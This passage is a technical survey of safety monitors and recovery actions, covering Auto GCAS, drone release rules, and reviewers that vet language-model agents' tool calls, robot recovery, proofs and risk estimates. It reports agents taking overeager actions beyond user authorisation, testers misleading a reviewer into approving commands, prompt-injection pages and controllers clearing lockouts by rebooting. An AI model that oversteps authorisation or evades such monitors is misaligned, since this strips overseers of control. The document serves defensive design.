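The system nearly did not enter service. According to Shapiro, it was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis lacked flying hours, which are needed to compare accident rates. When he added them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. The tests that followed ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

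The student who lost consciousness over Arizona on 5 May 2016 was the fourth pilot the system saved. The engine was at full afterburner, and Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* explains that the system started the recovery higher than usual because it assumed the throttle would stay there and the pilot would remain unconscious. But the student woke during the recovery and pulled up harder. He credited the system with getting him out of the roll and starting the recovery.

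Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower, apparently older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The US Navy is also about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

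These rescues are strong evidence that the recovery works when a pilot needs it. None of the rescue counts is accompanied by a count of unnecessary recoveries, so they do not show how well the system meets its second requirement.

### Latched and unlatched release

Once a recovery has started, the monitor needs a rule for ending it. In an unlatched system, the primary controller regains control as soon as the trigger condition clears. In a latched system, the recovery continues until the machine meets a separate release condition. Hobbs and colleagues give three examples: a fixed time has passed, the machine has reached a particular configuration, or a human operator has assessed the problem and returned control. Some systems may also need a supervised computer reset first.

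Auto GCAS latches briefly, holding the recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. An unlatched version might return control early in the pull-up, while the aircraft was still diving, because it would already predict a successful recovery. That prediction is valid only if the manoeuvre continues.

The pilot may still be unconscious when the recovery ends. Altunkaya and Özkol cite research that puts the total period of incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds. Auto GCAS can still release control because the aircraft is no longer heading for the ground. The monitor keeps running, so the system can recover the aircraft again if another dive begins. But repeated pull-ups can slow the aircraft, and the system does not activate when the aircraft is too slow.

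The parachute in the drone simulation is at the other extreme, because the autonomy never regains control after the parachute deploys. A latch like this is simple to verify, since nobody has to show that returning control is safe, but every false intervention ends the flight.

### Switching back and forth at a boundary

An unlatched monitor can switch rapidly between controllers, which engineers call chatter. Suppose a faulty primary controller keeps flying a drone towards a boundary at 2 m/s, and the recovery controller flies it away at the same speed. The monitor checks ten times a second and intervenes when the drone is 10 m from the boundary. After one update of recovery, the drone is 10.2 m away, so the monitor returns control. One update later, the drone is back at 10 m and the monitor intervenes again. The table compares this with three remedies, ignoring the time the drone needs to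 reverse.

| Release rule | What the drone does | Interventions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10 m | Reverses every 0.1 s | 300 |
| At 16 m | Flies away for 3 s and back for 3 s | 10 |
| After at least 5 s | Flies away for 5 s and back for 5 s | 6 |
| When an operator confirms | Flies to a safe distance and waits | 1, until confirmation |

A separate release threshold, as in the second row, gives the system hysteresis, so whichever controller is active stays active between 10 m and 16 m. A minimum hold time is simpler and works even if a noisy distance reading jumps across both thresholds. But it does not depend on the drone's surroundings, and backing away for five seconds could take the drone into a tree. A designer can require both the hold time and the release distance before control returns to the autonomy, and let the monitor choose a different recovery action if the current one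 becomes unsafe.

Human confirmation prevents the cycle only if the person has enough information to judge whether the fault has cleared. It also makes the machine wait for an answer, so it suits recovery actions that end in a state the machine can hold while it waits.

The release threshold should leave the primary controller enough room to do something useful. Suppose the recovery controller stops the drone at distance $d$ and releases it, and the primary controller immediately accelerates towards the boundary at $a$. Let $t$ be the time until the monitor triggers again and $\tau$ the latency before braking. The drone accelerates for $t + \tau$ seconds, covering $a(t+\tau)^2/2$. With braking as strong as its acceleration, it needs the same distance again to stop, so

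$$d = a(t + \tau)^2$$

With an acceleration of 4 m/s² and a latency of half a second, the drone must be 25 m from the boundary to guarantee two seconds without another intervention under the worst possible controller, and 121 m away to guarantee five seconds. Choosing a moderate gap and limiting the number of repeated interventions is more practical than guaranteeing a long interval.

Hobbs and colleagues also suggest blending the two controllers' commands near the boundary. This would spare the motors, but a faulty controller would still push the drone towards the boundary.

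### What a repeated intervention should mean

After an intervention, the monitor can return control to the primary controller, restrict the mission or lock the primary controller out, depending on the likely cause. If a gust pushed the drone towards the boundary and the primary controller's commands are acceptable again, returning control is reasonable. If every intervention happens beside the same wall, the primary controller may work well elsewhere, so the monitor could lower the speed limit or remove that part of the route. If the drone heads for the boundary every time the primary controller regains control, the recovery controller should stay in control and fly the drone to a landing site.

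Counting interventions over a fixed period is an easy way to detect the last case. Suppose a healthy controller triggers an intervention at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of three or more in a given ten-minute period is less than one in a million. The faulty drone with the 16 m release threshold would trigger its third intervention 12 seconds after its first. But a healthy controller's interventions may not be random, because a windy afternoon can produce several close together. The monitor could restrict the flight after the second intervention and lock the controller out after the third.

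Each retry also depends on the recovery working again. If a recovery fails once in 1,000 attempts, ten interventions a minute for half an hour would give a 26% chance of at least one failure. The designer should therefore allow fewer retries when the recovery is less reliable.

Repeated interventions can also mean that the monitor is wrong. If a position sensor has drifted, the monitor may detect a boundary where there is none and lock out a healthy controller. The recovery controller might then use the same wrong position to navigate. The monitor should therefore compare its reading with an independent one before a lockout. If the readings differ, the drone should use a recovery action that does not depend on the suspect sensor.

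Auto GCAS becomes inactive when a supporting subsystem fails and active again when the failure clears. This is reasonable when a trained pilot is in control. A drone with an unverified primary controller has no equivalent protection once its monitor stops working, so it should land while it still has a reliable recovery controller.

A lockout must also survive a restart, or a primary controller could clear it by crashing and rebooting. The designer has to decide who may lift the lockout and what they must check first. Auto GCAS records data about every recovery, and a similar record would let an engineer find out, before the drone flies again, whether the controller, the route or the monitor was at fault.

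## Recovery for software agents that act through tools

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions to complete a task. It acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software to run a command, open a web page, send a message or pay for something. The language model is the primary controller, and a safety monitor can check each call before it runs.

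| Agent's task | Reject or correct the call | Force a safe state | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Save it as a draft | Halt the session with nothing sent | Show the recipient and the text |
| Buy something | Refuse, or reduce the quantity | Cancel the order before dispatch | Show the seller and the total price |
| Write code | Refuse, or run it on a test copy | Restore the files from a checkpoint | Show the command and what it would delete |
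| Browse | Refuse to submit a form | Close the session and log out | Ask before entering personal details |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an earlier state. An agent usually asks the user through an approval prompt, which holds one tool call until the user answers. This gives the user less control than a handover in a car gives the driver, because the agent carries on with the task afterwards.

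The monitor has to be separate from the model. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the surrounding program enforces the permission rules. As Anthropic explains, prompt instructions affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

### Stopping is easier than undoing

A tool call has no effect until it runs, so the monitor can usually hold it for a second or a day, whereas a drone keeps moving while its monitor waits. The theory of suppressing and inserting actions assumes that actions can be held in this way. However, a price may expire during the wait, and a program that the agent launched earlier may keep running after the session halts. Halting an agent properly therefore includes finding and stopping whatever it started.

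A software agent's actions can be hard to undo. A car that brakes unnecessarily can drive on, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. It can send a correction, or request a refund for a purchase, but those are new actions, and the recipient may already have acted on the original email. A designer can allow time for recovery by delaying the effect, for example by holding outgoing email in an outbox for ten minutes while the monitor checks it for mistakes.

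The limits are also harder to state than a drone's boundary, which is a line on a map. Sending $100 to Bob may be fine if Bob is the user's son but a mistake if he is a new colleague with the same name. Similarly, uploading code is routine if it goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public one. The monitor therefore needs information about the destination and the user's intent as well as the command.

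### Rules that trigger before an action

The example of Bob comes from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, who created a small language for writing an agent's safety rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. For Bob, the trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. AgentSpec offers four responses:

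- end the task;
- ask the user to inspect the action;
- carry out a predefined action, such as increasing a car's following distance;
- tell the language model which rule it violated and have it choose another action.

The last response interrupts the user least, but it relies on the same unverified model that made the mistake, so the replacement action needs the same check as the original.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe executions. The difference probably comes from two categories in which the agent ran programs but left out the fault it had been told to include. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers, acting as the user, let about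 one in six flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

In tests with a household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with the rules. Checking the rules took about one to three milliseconds, compared with an average of 25 seconds for a coding task. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these are good results for anticipated hazards.

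Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs, but some were too narrow and others too broad. One covered only the sensitive files named in its examples, and another banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant. For the robot, the paper reports a precision (the share of flagged cases that were risky) of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. It also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases caught, but that share is normally the recall, so 70.96% is the safer figure to use as a detection rate.

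Pro2Guard, a later system from the same group, tries to intervene before a violation. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pro2Guard estimates the risk of a violation with a Markov chain, a model of how likely each state is to lead to another.

### Language models as reviewers

Fixed rules work poorly when the limit on an agent's actions depends on what the user meant. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each introduced a separate language model that reviews risky tool calls in place of the user.

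Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls. File reads and edits inside the project skip this review. For everything else, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something dangerous. A quick check flags suspicious calls, and a slower one reviews them again.

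| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. The second column comes from 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, but the third comes from only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate for both checks could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorised it to overwrite the code's shared history.

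After a block, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task, so a false intervention usually leads to one retry. At a rate of 0.4%, a session with 1,000 calls would have about four false interventions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total. Repeated blocks may be the fault of the monitor rather than the primary controller, as with repeated interventions on a drone. Anthropic says they usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's systems.

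OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. The sandbox resembles a geofence, and only actions that would cross it need approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
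|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With the reviewer, Codex interrupted the user three times, compared with the 720 interruptions manual approval would have required. The reviewer also denied 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. But testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, and it never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

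A browsing agent can also encounter a page with instructions meant to redirect it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier helps, because the average success rate was only 0.09% when the models ran without it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that if the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action does not run. Claude Code likewise denies an action if the server reviewing it returns no verdict. Doing nothing is usually a good default for software, but it can cause trouble if the blocked action would have completed a half-finished job.

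### A database migration interrupted halfway

A database migration changes how a database is organised, often while people are using it. Suppose an agent has to move the addresses of a shop's million customers into a new table. It copies them in 100 batches of 10,000. For each batch, it emails the roughly 200 customers whose addresses look incomplete. It should then switch the website to the new table and finally delete the old addresses.

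After 60 batches, a copying command fails, and the agent moves on to the deletion without finishing the copying. The website still uses the old addresses, and 400,000 of them have no copy. The monitor detects the command to delete live data and intervenes.

| Response | State of the database | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Block the deletion | Old addresses intact, agent still working | The agent may try to delete them another way |
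| Halt the session | Old addresses intact, 60% copied | The copies gradually go out of date |
| Restore a full backup | As it was before the migration | Recent orders disappear |
| Ask the user | Old addresses intact, agent waiting | The user may approve the deletion |

Blocking the deletion works best if the monitor gives the agent a reason it can act on. The agent can then retry the failed batch, copy the rest and check that the new table has a million addresses. Correcting the command carries a less obvious risk. If the monitor renamed the old addresses instead of deleting them, the data would be preserved, but the website would stop working because it looks for them under the old name.

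Halting the session does no immediate harm. But if 1,000 customers change their address each day, about 600 of them will be among those already copied. After a week, about 4,200 copies will be out of date, so nobody can simply resume at batch 61.

A database can group changes into a transaction, which it applies either completely or not at all. Halting the migration would undo everything if it were one transaction, but this agent saved each batch separately because long transactions can block other users. The cleanest way to recover is to delete the new table, because the old addresses are still complete. Restoring a backup from three hours earlier would also undo the migration, but it would erase every order placed since then, or 600 orders if the shop takes 200 an hour. Neither method recalls the 12,000 emails the agent has already sent, and a second attempt will send them again unless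 the agent kept a record.

Claude Code's own checkpoints would not help either. They restore files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but Anthropic warns that they do not track changes made by shell commands, the typed instructions that run other programs. Restoring a checkpoint could return the migration script to an earlier version but leave the database half migrated.

Asking the user is reasonable here because the website still works and the decision can wait. The agent should pause between batches, since a half-finished batch might lock records that customers need. When it asks, it should tell the user that 400,000 addresses have no copy and that the deletion is permanent, because a user who sees only the database command may not realise either.

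Before the deletion, someone can go back by removing the new table, but afterwards they need a complete new table or a backup. A designer could therefore require one approval and a fresh backup immediately before the deletion, rather than an approval for each of the 100 batches.

Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes agents attempting migrations on a production (live) database. Claude Code's classifier now blocks production migrations by default. To lift such a block, the user has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous. The approval normally covers only that action, so permission to copy a list of addresses should not extend to deleting the original list.

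### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect users only if users read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they look more carefully at a plan than at one command among dozens. The high approval rate for prompts could still be sensible, since most prompts concern harmless commands.

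Anthropic tested how often people reject dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while a classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

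The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Even so, 13.6% is far too low to rely on a prompt for protection without evidence from the people who will answer it.

A routine prompt would also add little behind the classifier. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

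Many users avoid permission prompts altogether, as pilots did with early ground-collision warnings. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks turned off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules are broad enough to permit almost any program. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

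Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Anthropic has made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is consistent with the evidence on fatigue if such reviews are rare. A designer can ask the user to approve the plan at the start and each irreversible step, and leave routine commands to the sandbox and the automated reviewer.

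### Robots run by language-model agents

General-purpose language models can now operate robots directly. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved an average success rate of 22% across 42 simulated tasks, more than several models trained specifically to control robots. Because most attempts still fail, how the robot responds to failure matters a great deal.

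*Harnessing Embodied Agents* places a separate program between the agent and the robot. Each of the robot's skills comes with a description of its risks, the permissions it needs and how to reverse it. When a skill fails, the program chooses from a fixed set of options.

| Option | Example for a failed grasp | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Try again, up to a set number of times | Another failure would do no harm |
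| Recovery skill | Move the arm to a better position | The robot still knows where the object is |
| Rollback | Release the object and draw back | The object can fall safely |
| Human approval | Pause until someone confirms | The robot can hold its position |
| Termination | End the action and let the agent plan again | Stopping is safe |

The conditions in the last column matter more for a robot than for a coding agent. A robot cannot undo pouring water, and stopping immediately is not always safe, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) also points out.

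Qin, Luan and colleagues tested their design in 1,000 simulated trials. It recovered from 90.7% of failures, compared with 32% to 38% for two methods that only checked actions beforehand. Rollback succeeded 53.3% of the time, partly because some skills cannot reverse their effects. When conditions became unsafe during an action, the robot continued in 22.2% of cases with their design and in every case with the other two methods.

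These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers set the monitor's chance of detecting a violation. They set it to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% in the four environments, an average of 60%, and the measured rate was 61.3%. The experiment therefore shows what the recovery program does with a detector of that quality, but not how well a real robot would detect violations.

The monitor detected a person coming too close only 24.8% of the time, because it checked for this in just one of the four environments. To fix this, the designer would have to turn on the check wherever a person might walk in, rather than improve the sensors.

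The program also blocked every high-risk action that lacked human approval, which shows that the robot waits for an answer. But the simulation generated the approvals at random, so the test did not measure whether a person would answer correctly.

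## Testing recovery and calculating the remaining risk

To judge whether a machine with a safety monitor is safe enough, an engineer needs to know how often the monitor will detect a dangerous error and how often the recovery action will then work. Mathematical proofs, simulations with deliberate faults and trials of the real machine can each provide part of this information. The engineer must then combine the results into an estimate of the remaining risk.

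### Proving that the switch works

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, presents a NASA method for proving that a monitor and a recovery controller together keep a machine safe. The method describes the machine as a "hybrid program", which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions such as switching controllers. A proof checker called PVS verifies each step of the proof. Because the method treats the primary controller as a black box, the proof holds for any controller, including a neural network, that stays within stated limits such as a maximum speed.

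Let $S$ be the safety limit, $M$ the condition under which the primary controller may stay in charge, and $G$ a condition from which the recovery works. The developer has to prove three statements:

1. At the start, the machine satisfies $S$, and either $M$ or $G$ holds.
2. While the primary controller runs under the monitor, the machine stays within $S$, and whenever $M$ stops being true, $G$ holds.
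3. From any state that satisfies $G$, the recovery controller keeps the machine within $S$ for as long as it runs.

Slagel and colleagues proved once, for all systems of this form, that these statements together guarantee $S$ at all times. If the primary controller can regain control, the developer must also prove that $M$ holds whenever the release condition is met. Another rule shows only that the recovery can return the machine to $M$, not that it always will.

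The second statement has to allow for the time between the monitor's checks. In one example, a drone flying between tall buildings meets another drone head-on. The two must stay a distance $D$ apart, either along the street or across it. The recovery controller accelerates sideways at $A$, so it needs $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds to move far enough aside. If neither drone flies faster than $V_{\max}$ and the monitor checks at least every $\tau$ seconds, the primary controller may stay in charge only while the gap is greater than

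$$D + 2V_{\max}\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right)$$

With a separation of 30 m, an acceleration of 4 m/s² and a top speed of 12 m/s, the sideways move takes 3.9 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs a gap of 125 m, and one that checks once a second needs 147 m.

In another example, an aeroplane must stay inside a circular airspace. The primary controller flies in an inner circle, and the recovery controller takes over in a ring around it and turns the aircraft back. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance flown between checks plus the diameter of the aircraft's turning circle. The aeroplane described earlier flies at 30 m/s and turns in a circle 320 m across, so with a check every half second the ring must be at least 335 m wide. The model leaves out wind, so a strong wind could push the aircraft out of the airspace during the turn even though the proof is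 correct for the model.

Engineers should test even a proved formula with numbers. In the paper's remaining example, one drone follows another, and the printed switching distance gets shorter as the checks become less frequent, which can't be right. Suppose the follower can fly 8 m/s faster than the leader, brakes at 4 m/s² and has a monitor that checks once a second. By ordinary mechanics, the switching distance should be 16 m more than the minimum spacing, but the printed formula gives only 6 m more. The computer-checked proof is in a separate file, so the mistake may be only in the printed version.

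### Checking each recovery plan in flight

NASA's method requires a proof that the recovery controller is safe, but some useful recovery controllers are too complicated to prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with a check during operation. At each step, an unverified recovery controller proposes a complete plan that begins with the primary controller's next command. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if the machine would stay safe throughout and indefinitely afterwards. If a plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine follows the last plan that passed.

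The safety proof shows that the machine always has a safe plan to follow, because it starts with one and the monitor only replaces it with another safe plan. This holds however badly the two controllers behave, provided the monitor's check is correct and its model matches the machine. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, so Mehmood and colleagues added a second theorem. It states that the monitor never intervenes if the primary controller always leaves a safe way to recover, the recovery controller always finds it, and the monitor always recognises it as safe.

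The design was tested on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards the opposite side, so that they would all meet in the middle. The recovery controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system, and most analysis of that system had covered only two aircraft. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
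|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary. With 15 aircraft, the closest pair stayed half a foot above the minimum separation. A monitor that intervenes only when it must will often let the system get that close to its limit, so the limit must include any allowance for errors in the model. Here the allowance was 1,000 feet, because aviation defines a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet.

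Each row in the table is one simulation from one starting arrangement, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but do not give a failure rate. Computing time could be a problem. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. The group would stay safe by following its stored plan, but the monitor would reject many good new plans because it could not finish checking them.

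### Injecting faults into a simulated car

Dangerous errors are rare, so testers often create them on purpose. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a car's neural network fails to detect a stationary obstacle. They recorded the network's commands on an empty road, then replayed them with an obstacle in place to test every safety design against the same error.

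An earlier design, Perception Simplex, adds a simple, verified obstacle detector that uses a laser scanner. If the network misses a nearby obstacle, the car brakes to a stop. But this detector has no information about lanes, so the car also stops for obstacles beside its path. Synergistic Simplex lets the detector use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. The car then brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away.

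| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No car completed the route with an obstacle in its own lane, because the test ended when the car stopped. To avoid such stops, the safety layer in Synergistic Simplex can also send the obstacle's location to the planner, which can then find another route. The driving network in the first simulator could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the method with a different planner in a second simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They have not yet tested both directions of communication in one car.

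The first simulator's roads had no traffic. The safety guarantee holds only when obstacles are stationary and sensors work, and the tests also assumed correct lane detection. This last assumption matters because if the network missed an obstacle and misjudged which lane it is in, Synergistic Simplex might not brake, although Perception Simplex would.

Bansal and colleagues calculate the probability of failure when a lane error and a missed obstacle are both present. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane error causes a failure by itself, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle causes one if nothing intervenes, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error misleads the verified detector. The probability of failure is then $f_1$ with Perception Simplex, $f_1 + f_2 f_3(1 - f_1)$ with Synergistic Simplex, and $f_1 + f_2(1 - f_1)$ with no protection. If $f_1$ and $f_3$ are 50% and $f_2$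 is 90%, the probabilities are 50%, 72.5% and 95%.

The researchers point out that neither design guarantees safety when both errors occur. They classify lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in this car, one network produces both outputs from the same cameras and laser scanner, so glare or a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once.

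### NASA's drone flights

In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues report two series of flights with the NASA monitor whose table of 16 risk combinations appeared earlier. During the first 61 flights, the onboard computer recorded the recovery actions it would have chosen but could not send them to the autopilot, so the researchers could check its choices without the aircraft acting on a wrong one. During the next 54, the computer could act on its choices, and the pilot had a switch to cut it off.

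The eight-rotor drone flew over an empty test range, and the researchers added virtual buildings and crowds to its map. They also set the software's wind input to a constant 8 m/s, which made it rate a loss of control as probable. On flight 97, the drone hovered twice near virtual buildings, set off for its landing site when it approached a crowd, and began an immediate landing over a denser crowd. It was also close to a building, which called for a hover, but landing had the higher priority. The software therefore worked as designed, although landing over a real crowd might have hurt the people the monitor was meant to protect.

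After each response, the pilot took over, usually within seconds, and flew the drone past the hazard. The researchers did not set out to test what the autopilot did after it changed mode. The flights are therefore good evidence that the monitor can detect these hazards, choose an action and start it, but weak evidence that the action would finish safely. The commercial autopilot being monitored also flew the recoveries, so the tests did not cover an autopilot failure. Ancel and colleagues write that a full design would need an independent, highly assured controller to handle such a failure. They also acknowledge that testing with virtual hazards fell short of full validation.

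Real flights can still reveal problems that nobody anticipated. On flight 115, the drone was approaching a virtual building when its radio signal weakened. The autopilot's own failsafe started flying the drone to a landing site before the monitor could respond to the building. A simulation would have included this interaction only if someone had thought to model it.

Moore, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance*, define each application by its vehicle, mission, surroundings and risk tolerance. They rate risk tolerance as moderate for small delivery drones and low for air taxis. The same monitor would therefore need stronger evidence for use in an air taxi than in a delivery drone.

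Trials in ordinary traffic produce very few recoveries. If a car makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 300,000 hours of driving to observe 300 recoveries. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash, but drives that needed no recovery did not test whether the system could perform one.

| Evidence | What it can cover | What it leaves open |
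|---|---|---|
| Proof | Every state and command in the model | Whether the model matches the machine |
| Simulation with injected faults | Many dangerous errors, at no risk | Whether the faults, sensors and motion are realistic |
| Flight or road trials | The real machine, including unplanned problems | Rare errors and rare conditions |

A developer can use a few trials with a real drone to check the proof and the simulations. For example, if the drone needs 22 m to stop where the model predicts 18 m, both need a new braking figure.

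### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a recovery works in all of $n$ trials. If its true probability of failure is $q$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The developer can then state with 95% confidence that the recovery fails no more often than $q$.

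| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 54 | 5.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,670 | 0.18% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row has the same number of trials as each configuration in the car simulations. The 26% figure is optimistic for those simulations, because the ten runs repeated one scene with recorded commands and were hardly separate trials. The fourth row matches the 1,670 automatic recoveries in the F-16 ground-collision tests. The second row does not apply to NASA's 54 flights, because each flight could include several recoveries and the pilot interrupted most of the recoveries described.

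Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider random testing feasible for supporting failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000, the last row of the table. Testers must draw cases with the same probabilities as in real operation and be able to reliably tell success from failure. One failure raises the upper bound to about $4.7/n$. If the developer then fixes the software, the count starts again because the earlier trials tested a different program.

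A rare condition can also be missing from the trials. Suppose 1% of recoveries happen in strong wind and all of those fail. A random sample of 300 recoveries would still have a 5% chance of including no windy case. The developer can avoid this by testing windy cases separately and weighting the result by the share of recoveries that happen in strong wind. This may be much higher than the share of flights that do, because strong wind may also be the reason the drone needs a recovery.

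### The risk per hour

The test results can now go into a formula. Let $\lambda$ be the number of dangerous errors per hour and $c$ the probability that the monitor detects one. Let $p$ be the probability that the recovery action then fails, and $\varphi$ the number of false interventions per hour. An error that nothing stops causes harm $H$, and a completed recovery causes a smaller harm $h$, such as the risk of landing in a field. The expected harm per hour is

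$$R = \lambda\,[(1-c) + cp]\,H + [\lambda c(1-p) + \varphi]\,h$$

The first term counts the errors the monitor misses and those it detects but cannot recover from. The second counts the harm from successful recoveries and from unnecessary ones. The formula assumes that an unnecessary recovery does no more harm than a successful one.

In a hypothetical example, a drone makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours ($\lambda = 0.001$). Its monitor detects 99% of these errors but also intervenes falsely once every 100 hours ($\varphi = 0.01$). If an unhandled error counts as one unit of harm, the risk without a monitor would be $10^{-3}$ units per hour.

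| Action | $p$ | $h$ | Risk per hour, $\varphi = 0.01$ | Risk per hour, $\varphi = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command rejection | 0.05 | 0 | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Landing | 0.01 | 0.002 | $4.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Handover | 0.2 | 0.0005 | $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-4}$ |

With one false intervention every 100 hours, landing is the safest option because it fails least often. About half of its risk comes from unnecessary landings, so if the monitor makes ten times as many false interventions, the risk from landing rises fivefold and command rejection becomes the safest. Landing and command rejection are equally risky at about one false intervention every 53 hours. Handover is the riskiest in both cases because the operator fails to recover the drone one time in five.

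Missed detections contribute $10^{-5}$ to every figure in the table, whichever action the designer chooses, so reducing this part of the risk requires a better monitor.

The share of interventions that are false is

$$\frac{\varphi}{\varphi + \lambda c}$$

With $\varphi = 0.01$, this comes to 91%, even though the monitor detects 99% of dangerous errors, because the errors are so rare that false interventions outnumber them ten to one. With $\varphi = 0.1$, the share is 99%. Almost every intervention an operator saw would be false, and the operator might switch the monitor off, as pilots did with early ground-collision warnings.

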